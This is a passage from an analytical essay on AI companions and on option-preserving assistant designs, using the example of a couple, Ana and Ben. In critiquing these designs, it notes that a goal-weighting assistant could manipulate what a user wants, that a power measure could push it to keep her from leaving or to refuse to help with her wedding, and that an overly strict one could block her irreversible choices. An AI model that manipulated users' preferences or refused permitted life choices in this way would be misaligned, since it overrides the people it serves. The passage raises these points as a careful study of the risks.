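The clearest benefit is that talking to a chatbot can make people feel less lonely. In "AI Companions Reduce Loneliness" (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that a short conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as well as a conversation with another person, and better than watching videos. Loneliness also fell when people talked to the companion every day for a week. People rated their loneliness soon after the conversation, and these ratings don't show what happened to their friendships.

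Relief from loneliness could weaken or strengthen relationships. Loneliness is unpleasant partly because the discomfort makes people seek company, much as hunger makes them look for food. A man who feels less lonely after half an hour with a chatbot may not bother to ring his brother. But if he does ring, he may be more cheerful and so easier to talk to.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average and spent slightly less time socializing with people. Both changes would be consistent with the chatbot replacing some of their human company, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year could also explain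 them.

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and socialized less. The researchers adjusted for how lonely and sociable people had been at the start, but people chose how much to use the chatbot. Someone whose best friend moved away in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more, even if it did her no harm.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion chatbot or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and most did so nearly every day. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health, or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships with other people. The chatbot users had a stronger desire to connect with others after one week and after two, though not after three. This counts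 against the idea that a few minutes with a chatbot quickly reduces the desire for company.

The study is weaker evidence about people who use a chatbot for hours. Ten minutes a day leaves plenty of time for friends, and a study of this size could miss a small effect. Participants also used the chatbot because researchers asked them to, whereas people who look for a companion on their own may be trying to make up for a lack of company. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more.

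In about 4,150 of the conversations in Sharma and colleagues' transcripts, users showed moderate or severe attachment to Claude, most often treating it as a kind of therapist or romantic partner. Some gave it a name and kept an anniversary. In conversations that showed strong dependence on Claude, roughly a quarter of the users seemed to have no working support from other people, because they had nobody, were estranged from their families or had rejected help. The transcripts can't show whether these users lost touch with people because of Claude or turned to Claude because they had already lost touch.

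The chatbot trials come closer to measuring real relationships than most research on advice does, because they asked people about their social lives. But they asked only the person using the chatbot, and mostly about company in general, such as how lonely they felt and how much time they spent with people. If Ana started telling a chatbot about her day instead of telling Ben, and joined a second choir to fill her evenings, her loneliness might not change and her time with people might even go up. She would be doing well on both measures, and the researchers would have to ask Ben to learn that she had stopped talking to him.

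## Could an assistant protect options without making people substitutable?

A measure of Ana's loneliness or options alone will miss much of what happens between her and Ben. The measure could also count what the two of them can attain together, a possibility Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote. An assistant could list goals that belong to a group, estimate how well the group could attain each one, and add the power of groups to the power of individuals.

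Running a bakery could then be a goal of Ana and Ben as a couple. If the assistant filled Ana's Saturdays with interviews and Ben gave up looking at premises, they would be less likely to run a bakery together. The assistant would record a loss, even if Ana could easily open a bakery with someone else.

### Who counts as a group, and who may leave it

Somebody has to decide which groups count. If every possible group does, ten people make 1,023 groups, including 45 pairs. Heitzig and Potham combine the power of individuals using an axiom called Anonymity, under which the total depends on how power is spread and not on who has it. Suppose the same axiom applied to pairs. If Ana and Ben's power as a pair fell from 2 bits to 1, while Ana and Marco's rose from 1 bit to 2, the total would stay the same, so the assistant would still be treating people as substitutes, but in pairs.

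A designer could instead count only groups that people have declared, such as couples in which both partners have told the assistant that they are a couple. That would exclude Ana and Marco. It would also give a say to whoever is good at declaring groups, such as the elders of a strict religious community.

The larger difficulty comes when one member wants to leave. In the simplest setting of Heitzig and Potham's formula, the total is:

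total = −log₂ (2^−I₁ + 2^−I₂ + …), where each I is one party's power in bits

Suppose Ana, Ben and the couple have 1 bit of power each, so the total is −log₂ 1.5, or about −0.58. If Ana leaves and the couple stays on the list with 0 bits, the total falls below −0.58 however much power she gains. The same feature of the formula protects Ben's last choice when it covers only individuals, but if the formula also covered couples, it would give the assistant a reason to keep Ana from leaving him.

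Taking the couple off the list when she leaves has the opposite effect. Every entry lowers the total a little, so if Ana and Ben still have 1 bit each after they part, the total rises from −0.58 to 0. The assistant would have a reason to break up any couple whose members would be no worse off individually. Heitzig and Potham expect related problems about who counts as human, similar to those in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people.

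An assistant would be safer if it counted a group's plans only while every member wants them, and gave the group no weight in whether someone stays. It would still take into account that the interviews were ruining the bakery, because Ana wants the bakery. But if she stopped wanting it, the assistant would help her leave as readily as if the couple had never been on the list.

### Weighting the goals Ana has

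The measure in Heitzig and Potham's main proposal assigns the same value to a life with Carl, whom Ana met once at a wedding, as to an equally attainable life with Ben. Under their compromise, the assistant would gradually learn what Ana wants and weight each goal by how likely it is that she has that goal.

The table applies such weights to the earlier example, in which Ana has a 0.9 chance of a life with Ben and a 0.1 chance of a life with Carl, and the chances then swap. It shows the weighted sum of the squared chances, assuming that she wants one of the two.

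| Assistant's estimate that Ana wants Ben | Score with Ben at 0.9 and Carl at 0.1 | Score with Ben at 0.1 and Carl at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 40% | 0.33 | 0.49 |

If the assistant is 90% sure that she wants Ben, she loses about 3 bits from the swap, whereas she lost nothing under the unweighted measure. Ben now matters because she wants him. But if the assistant's estimate drops below 50%, it will prefer that she end up with Carl.

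It could easily drop that far, because Ana is more likely to write to her assistant after a quarrel than after an ordinary evening. The assistant may see three complaints about Ben and nothing about the forty dinners where nothing went wrong. The robot that guessed where a trapped person wanted to go made a similar mistake when her real destination wasn't on its list.

Heitzig and Potham point out that a designer can adjust how fast the assistant learns and unlearns. An assistant that learns fast could treat one bad fortnight as the end of the relationship, and one that unlearns slowly could still be planning the wedding months after Ana has decided against it. Bagchi, in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, explains why no speed is safe. A change of mind often looks sudden to other people because they see only the new behaviour and not the reasons, which may have been building up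 for a long time. An assistant that learns from Ana's behaviour would have the same problem.

Weighting also gives the assistant an incentive to change what Ana wants, which the unweighted measure doesn't. After the swap, the assistant's score is 0.09 if she wants Ben and 0.73 if she wants Carl, so it could raise its score by persuading her to want Carl. The designer would have to rule that out separately.

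Heitzig and Potham also describe a different combination, in which the assistant works towards what its user wants, but only in ways that don't reduce people's power overall in the long run. On some of the lists of goals considered earlier, marrying Ben reduces Ana's power by 3 bits, so the assistant would have to refuse to help with the wedding unless someone else gained enough power to make up for her loss.

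Weighting is still worthwhile if Ana can see and correct the assistant's estimate, and if her explicit statements outweigh anything the assistant has inferred.

### Being able to make a promise

An assistant might respect Ana's wish to marry Ben but still try to keep every step reversible by suggesting a shorter lease or a later wedding date. The philosophy of promising gives a reason to think this takes something away from her.

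According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one family of theories treats promising as people's power to obligate themselves by saying so. Murphy (2025), who defends a rival account based on Hume's, says this has perhaps become the prevalent view and credits it to Joseph Raz. Raz thought the power to promise rests on people's interest in forming special bonds with particular others. Shiffrin similarly considers the power integral to conducting close relationships in a morally good way.

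David Owens distinguishes a promise from a forecast. If a colleague says she will probably drive you home, she gives you information, but if she promises to, she gives you the authority to decide whether she has to. Someone who could only forecast her own behaviour could give people information, but not this authority.

Fried (2019), in *Contract as Promise*, applies the idea to contracts. Someone who can let others hold her to her word later has more options now than someone who can't, and she is free not to use the extra one. Similarly, nobody thinks a person is less free because she can give her property away for good. Fried replies to the objection that being bound conflicts with freedom by arguing that every plan limits what a person can do later, whether the plan is to train for the Olympics or to walk across a room.

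If Ben won't buy the house unless Ana promises to pay half the mortgage for five years, they can get it only because she is able to make that promise. An assistant that blocks every irreversible step would deprive her of both the house and the power to give Ben that assurance. Heitzig and Potham's assistant is less strict, since it delays irreversible orders but eventually obeys them. An assistant that counted promising as an option would go further and help her write the promise down.

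Kraus (2009), in *Personal Sovereignty and Normative Power Skepticism*, traces an objection to Raz's argument from Hume to the legal philosophers Donald Regan and Michael Pratt. The objection is that it may be desirable for people to be able to bind themselves, but that doesn't show that they can, just as the fact that a million dollars would greatly increase someone's financial freedom doesn't show that she has it. Kraus replies that the power rests on people's entitlement to decide how to live, not on its good effects, and that this entitlement includes deciding to take on responsibilities they could have avoided.

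An assistant's designer doesn't need to settle this dispute. On Hume's account, promises bind because the practice of keeping them helps people coordinate, as Ana and Ben need to do. All sides can agree that Ben has more reason to buy the house if Ana makes a promise, and that she loses something if she can't make one.

Bagchi's objection is more troublesome. She accepts that promising gives people a valuable kind of control over their lives, but says that it puts what someone valued when she promised ahead of what she has come to value since. If Ana promises at thirty to stay in the town for good, she still has to keep that promise at forty, when she may want something else because she has gone on thinking.

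The legal philosopher Dori Kimel suggested that people can soften their promises by adding conditions, and that a friend or partner should often release someone from a promise that turns out badly. Bagchi answers that the earlier self also chooses the conditions, and may have no doubts when doing so. A condition such as "unless I decide you're not worth the trouble" would make the promise worthless. A duty to release people is also easier to accept when their circumstances have changed than when only their minds have.

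### An obligation with two keys

Ana may be able to be bound and still be free to leave. Molina (2023), in *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation*, argues that a person can owe something to another and keep the power to release herself. He compares the obligation to a lock. Only the person who received a promise has the key, whereas both people have one after what Molina calls a commitment, a term he uses more narrowly than usual.

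In Molina's main example, Paula and John agree to be sexually faithful. While the agreement lasts, John may expect Paula to keep to it and blame her if she doesn't. But she can end the obligation at any time by telling him that she is ending it. Changing her mind in private isn't enough. Molina thinks members of a political party likewise owe it their loyalty until they resign.

Hobbes would have said that this is no obligation, since for him obligation begins where liberty stops. Molina replies that the form of an obligation should fit its purpose. A duty not to injure people would be pointless if anyone could cancel it at will, but fidelity is valuable partly because each person could end the arrangement and doesn't. Although John can no longer demand that Paula be faithful once she releases herself, Molina thinks she can still wrong him by doing so without good reason, for example if it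 does him serious harm.

This describes most couples well, and it explains how marriage vows can mean something even when either spouse can get a divorce. But it gives Ben less than he wants, because if Ana can cancel her obligation by telling him, he can count on being told but not on five years of mortgage payments.

They could use both forms. Ana could promise to pay her share of the mortgage, so that only Ben could release her from it, and commit herself in Molina's sense to living with him. Molina notes that courts make a similar distinction in divorces. They don't generally compensate anyone for a broken vow, but they may compensate a spouse who gave up a career in the belief that the marriage would last. Ana's assistant could help her draft the agreement about money, ask once whether she is sure, and leave her to tell Ben herself that she is committed to living with him.

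Counting promises as options has a risk that none of these arguments removes. Once Ana can bind herself, other people can pressure her to do it. By contrast, a woman who can't sign her pension over to her husband never has to refuse when he asks for it.

### Keeping the way out and leaving Marco alone

The remaining proposal is simpler and needs no new formula. The assistant would protect Ana's ability to leave Ben but do nothing to find or keep a replacement for him. The proposal follows from the distinction between a way out and a substitute, and from the evidence that being able to leave can protect people who stay.

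The assistant would remind her to renew her professional licence and to keep some savings in her own name. It would check whether her right to live in the country depended on the marriage and, if so, tell her how to change that. It would remember her choir friends' birthdays. It would stop writing to Marco in her name, and it wouldn't send her lists of men, rate Ben against anyone, or ask every month whether she was happy. It would look for jobs if she asked, starting with those she could do from Ben's town.

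The hard cases involve people who are both a source of support and a possible substitute for a partner. Suppose Ana has been friends with Leo since school. He has a spare room, he once lent her two months' rent, and at twenty-three they nearly became a couple. If the assistant dropped him because he might become a rival, it would cut Ana off from the person most likely to take her in, as a jealous husband would. If it kept him in reserve as a possible partner, it would be treating him as she treated Marco, which would be unfair to Leo too.

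Leo is both a friend and a possible alternative to Ben, so the assistant can't solve this by deciding which he is. It can look at what prompts its reminders. If it suggests calling Leo because his mother is having an operation, or because Ana hasn't seen him since March, the reminder is about the friendship. If it suggests calling him whenever Ana and Ben have quarrelled, it is treating him as an alternative to Ben, even if it never mentions romance. A designer could test for this by checking whether the assistant suggests calling Leo more often after Ana complains about Ben, and whether it would do so less if Leo got married.

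That test needs an exception. If Ana writes at eleven at night that she can't stay in the house, the assistant should tell her that Leo has a spare room. The quarrel is the reason to mention Leo, but the assistant is helping her find somewhere to sleep rather than suggesting him as a possible partner.

If Ana left, she would have nobody waiting for her, but with work, friends and a choir she could build another life and perhaps meet someone later. An accepted drawback of the proposal is that this is slower than going straight to Marco and, for people who dread being alone, may not feel like an option at all.

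Ben may also mind Ana's separate savings, because he could take them, like a short lease, as a sign that she doesn't expect to stay. It would help if they both kept some money of their own and agreed on it openly, so that it was an ordinary part of living together. It would help less if Ana's assistant moved the money without telling him, although in some relationships a person needs secrecy to stay safe.

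### When her word isn't enough

Suppose instead that Ben reads Ana's messages, keeps her bank card and has made her stop seeing Leo. She tells the assistant that she has promised to stay with him, that the savings account should be closed, and that the assistant must never mention leaving again.

Most of these proposals would now do harm. A measure of what the couple can attain together might show that they are doing well. An assistant that weighted her goals would infer that she wants to stay, because she says so and acts accordingly. One that respected her ability to make binding commitments would help her keep the promise. Even the assistant that protects ways out would close the account if it took every instruction at face value.

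Molina's second key is also hard for her to use. Paula releases herself by telling John, which is reasonable when the worst that can happen is that he is hurt. But a woman who is afraid of her husband may need to be in another town before he finds out that anything has changed. So the assistant should never require her to tell him before it helps her, and it should never tell him itself.

The law offers a partial model, because it doesn't let people bind themselves completely. Bagchi notes that people can't sell themselves into slavery, and workers can't bind themselves to overly broad agreements not to work for a competitor. She suggests that such limits, which look paternalistic, can also protect a person's later self from her earlier one.

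An assistant could have a similar minimum that applies whatever commitments a user states. It would help Ana marry, move, sign a long lease and give up Marco for good. It would not help anyone remove her last access to money, her identity papers or her means of contacting people outside the house. If she asked it to close her only account, it would explain the risk and leave that step to her. This interferes only slightly with a contented woman who likes joint accounts, because she can still close the account herself.

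Recognizing coercion is harder than deciding what to do about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 couples in 100 involve coercion, and that the assistant correctly suspects 80% of them but also suspects 10% of the others. It would suspect 4 couples rightly and 9 or 10 wrongly, so if it told the woman in each suspected couple that her partner was abusive, it would usually be wrong.

So the assistant's response should do little harm if the suspicion is mistaken. It could say that some people in her position like to have the number of a confidential helpline, and offer it without passing judgment on Ben. Most women would ignore the offer and lose nothing. But if her husband reads her phone every night, even the offer could be dangerous, so the assistant would first have to find out whether anyone else would see it.
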